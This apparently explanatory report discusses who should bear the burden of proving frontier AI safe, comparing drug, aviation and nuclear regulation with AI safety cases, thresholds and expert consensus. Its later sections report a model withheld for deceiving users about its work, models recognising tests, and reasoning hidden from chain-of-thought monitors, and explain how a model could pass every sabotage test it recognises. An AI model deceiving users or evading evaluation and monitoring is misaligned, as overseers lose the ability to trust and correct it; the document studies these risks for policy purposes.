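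Geoffrey Irving's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), a Time essay of 3 October, suggests that the information may not come in time. Irving was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation. He puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. This rough figure reflects his view that several basic disputes about AI safety are unresolved, and he expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course.

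According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving names four skills that would be enough for an AI system to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. He thinks companies deliberately train for skills very close to these. Evaluators can measure such skills fairly directly, but it is much harder to test whether a system would ever use them against people.

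If Irving is right, a government that waits for proof of danger may get it too late, and a pause that lasts until experts agree may never end. He still wants a pause now, which makes sense if its purpose is to develop better methods rather than settle the argument. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* reports that he would use a slowdown to pursue a much broader range of theoretical and experimental research. But the need to act under uncertainty doesn't by itself favour stopping, because someone who fears that a pause would become permanent could use the same reasoning to go ahead.

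Yudkowsky and Soares reject waiting for a warning. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody knows where the critical thresholds are and that a company could automate all its research without any alarming event beforehand. The Hugging Face attack shows that some warnings come, but one may not come before the most dangerous step.

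### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

Other industries have long required companies to prove safety before they sell or operate something dangerous.

| Field in the United States | Who carries the burden | What evidence counts | What risk officials tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The manufacturer, before it sells the drug | Laboratory work, then controlled trials in people | No fixed number; the benefits must outweigh the harms for the patients who will take it |
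| Large passenger aircraft | The manufacturer, before the design enters service | Engineering analysis, ground tests and test flights | About one catastrophic failure of a given kind in a billion flight hours |
| Nuclear power | The operator, before it builds and runs a reactor | Analysis of how equipment and people could fail, inspections and operating records | A published safety goal for people living nearby |
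| Frontier AI | Mostly the official who wants to stop a model | The company's tests, and outside tests that it permits | No agreed level |

The rule for medicines is less strict during research. A company may usually begin human trials 30 days after it sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency objects. The company starts with a few volunteers and adds more as the evidence improves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar progression from research in isolated computer environments to use by employees and then to outside use, with a safety review before each step. However, AI research could endanger people who aren't taking part, which drug trials rarely do, and an AI system could help design its successor.

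Tests alone can't establish very low risks. To be 95% confident of meeting aviation's standard of less than one failure in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of failure-free testing. They rely instead on parts with known failure rates and on independent backups. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the behaviour of a new model, and two monitors built from similar models may miss the same problem.

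Safety rules also depend on who judges the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a developer's framework that relies on private assessors. It suggests that the government might assess frontier companies faster and more independently than private assessors, since there are only about five such companies. It also finds that the framework would hold companies liable for severe harm but leaves others to write a workable legal standard.

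Liability postpones part of the burden of proof until after an accident. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on the liability rules for nuclear energy, aviation software and health care to propose fuller safety documentation. They argue that companies' secrecy makes it hard to verify safety claims or to assign responsibility when something goes wrong. Better records would help with ordinary accidents, but would be of little use after a catastrophe that left no court to hear the case.

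### A nuclear safety goal beside estimates of AI catastrophe

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a safety goal for people who live near a reactor. Their average risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident was to be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. Accidents killed about five in 10,000 Americans each year, so the goal works out at a risk of roughly one in two million a year.

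Estimates for AI are many times higher. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 0.38%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a much higher figure for an AI takeover in a November lecture series, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but spoke only for himself.

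| Source | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1986 | 0.00005% a year | A reactor's neighbour dies promptly in an accident |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | AI causes human extinction |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | AI causes human extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | 10% to 20% within thirty years | AI causes human extinction |
| Irving, 2026 | About 50%, no date | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI |
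| Christiano, 2026 | About 50% | AI takes over, if people build it as fast and as easily as they can |

The lower end of Hinton's range, spread evenly over thirty years, is about 0.35% a year, or 7,000 times the nuclear goal. But this ratio compares a prediction with a target for how much risk to accept, and the risks themselves are very different. The nuclear goal concerns the risk to one neighbour of a nuclear plant, whereas extinction would kill everyone together and end any chance of recovery. Christiano's figure also assumes that people take no serious precautions, so it would be a mistake to quote it as his forecast.

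The AI estimates also lack a track record comparable to the one behind the nuclear figures. Nuclear engineers calculate risk from records of failed pumps, valves and power supplies, and can check their results against experience. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage, which showed that some early estimates were too optimistic.

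The gap remains even if the evidence is weak. Someone who gave Hinton's lower figure a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise assumed no risk, would still estimate a risk about 70 times the nuclear goal. A society might reasonably accept more risk from AI in the hope of greater benefits, but it would then have to defend that choice openly.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody else still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and suggests that a safety case should ideally cap the probability of catastrophe.

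The proof required depends as much on a system's stated use as on the system itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a defensible argument for deploying a system "in a given context". A case for letting customers use a model to write software would not cover letting the same model design its successor, where a subtle fault could spread further and stay hidden longer.

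On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies should have structured safety documentation before starting or continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, sets out the procedure:

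1. The training team writes a case covering alignment, isolation and monitoring.
2. Another employee looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. A priority alert that nobody answers in time stops the run automatically. If a new flaw might invalidate the case, the company starts its plan for pausing every affected run.
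5. After a serious incident, the company investigates and publishes its findings.

This plan puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the dissenting report and individual vetoes make doubts harder to ignore. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Auditors would get enough access to check the case, but no veto. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, isn't sure the plan would be enough but thinks carrying it out fully would put the industry "miles ahead" of its present practice.

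The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Read narrowly, they would require a safety case for training a successor model but not for using the current model to develop it. OpenAI's November policy partly fills this gap with its review before internal use.

A safety case can also exist without anyone understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) that a good case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. That may no longer hold when staff work under time pressure and AI writes much of the documentation. A model might even draft the safety case for its own use in research.

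One proposal is to assess the manager who makes the decision. The manager would have to show that they understand the decision, how the company has framed it, the system and its surroundings, and the argument for safety. For each, evaluators would check whether the manager could explain it, reason about it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it. The manager would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. If a model were about to work on its successor, an evaluator might ask the manager what would happen if the main monitor failed and how long anyone would take to notice.

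Barrett and colleagues were able to apply the method to an imaginary robotics company and to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It changed the engineering as they went along, but they have not yet used the tests on real decision-makers. The method could show that a manager doesn't understand a system well enough to approve it, but the manager would have to gain that understanding some other way.

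### Capability thresholds

Under a capability threshold, development proceeds by default until a model reaches a set level of capability, and beyond that level the company has to show adequate safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Amodei's proposed thresholds would work similarly, with an agency in charge.

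OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has three tracked categories, one of which is AI self-improvement. That category reaches the Critical level with either an AI research scientist of superhuman ability or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The speed test is more objective, but it comes late. If a company needed three months at that pace to be sure it had met the threshold, it would by then have made 15 months of progress by 2024 standards.

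Thresholds also cover only the dangers somebody thought to list. MIRI considers this a potentially fatal weakness, since it expects a system that surpasses people in new ways to behave unpredictably. Rodriguez adds that companies set their own thresholds, evaluate their own models and can change the thresholds whenever they like.

An outside agency could set the thresholds, but it would need a measure it could check. OpenAI's favoured measure, perplexity, isn't ready for this. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the published figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

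### Why present tests may not settle the matter

Safety tests catch some problems. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because tests found more deception than in the previous model, including failures to be honest with users about what it had done. A model that is bad at hiding its faults, or has no reason to hide them, will often fail a good test.

The tests are less reliable when a model can detect that it is being tested. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of samples when Astra reasoned at length. OpenAI lists this awareness among the limitations of its alignment results.

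How much a model's ability to recognise tests matters depends on which tests it recognises, not just on the overall percentage. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test. If it had an even chance of recognising each one, it would get through ten tests only about once in a thousand attempts. But if it recognised every sabotage test and no routine programming test, it could recognise half of all the tests and still pass every one that mattered.

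Evaluators also read a model's chain of thought, the written record of its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation on a "substantial decrease" in how well this record reveals misbehaviour. Astra has more control than Sol did over what it writes there, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Forkast reports that monitors that see only a model's actions work better with Astra than with Sol. Such monitors help when an action is visibly harmful, but less when a model makes a poor choice in a research experiment that is hard to notice.

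OpenAI attributes little or none of the decline to recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* expresses doubt about this. Developers could give up the technique if it is the cause, but if the decline comes from greater general ability, the written record of a model's reasoning will probably become less useful with each generation. The post also questions whether all of Astra's better behaviour is good news, since a model that is better at hiding misalignment could get the same scores as one that is more aligned.

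Some evidence comes only from using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests and then restored limited use. A rule that forbade all use until a company proved its model safe would have prevented OpenAI from finding these failures. A better rule would allow small trials on work where people can undo mistakes, and require much stronger evidence before a model works on its successor.

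Even a good record in such trials might not carry over to a much more capable system. Irving thinks companies' plans for alignment might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will still work once AI goes from human-level to superhuman.

### What would count as scientific consensus

The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its prohibition only after "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable. A more permissive rule could allow development until there was consensus that it was dangerous. Estimates of the risk range from 0.38% to about 50%, so neither consensus exists, and whoever chooses between these rules largely decides, for now, whether development continues.

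Averaging the estimates would not produce agreement, because an agency could get very different answers depending on the method it chose. The ordinary average of 0.38% and 50% is about 25%, while the geometric mean, another standard way to combine probabilities, is about 4%.

Experts can still agree on a decision when they disagree about the size of the risk. If the public's representatives set the maximum acceptable risk at 1%, someone who puts the risk at 3% and someone who puts it at 50% would both refuse permission. A panel could therefore vote on a narrower question, such as whether a company has shown that using one model to build another keeps the risk within the limit. Broad consensus might mean that nine in ten members agree, that they come from different disciplines and employers, and that the dissenters publish their reasons.

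Many qualified panel members would have ties to the companies, but such ties don't reliably predict their views. Christiano, for example, serves on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee and considers the risk of a takeover exceptionally high.

Panel members could also say before each round of tests which results would change their minds. That would make it harder for either side to dismiss unwelcome results afterwards. It would not persuade Yudkowsky and Soares, who discount success with weaker systems. Requiring unanimity would in effect give them a veto until somebody found a different kind of evidence.

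Consensus can also take a long time. In 1995, the UN's climate panel found that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. It did not call human-caused warming "unequivocal" until 2021, although scientists had measurements of the actual atmosphere throughout those 26 years.
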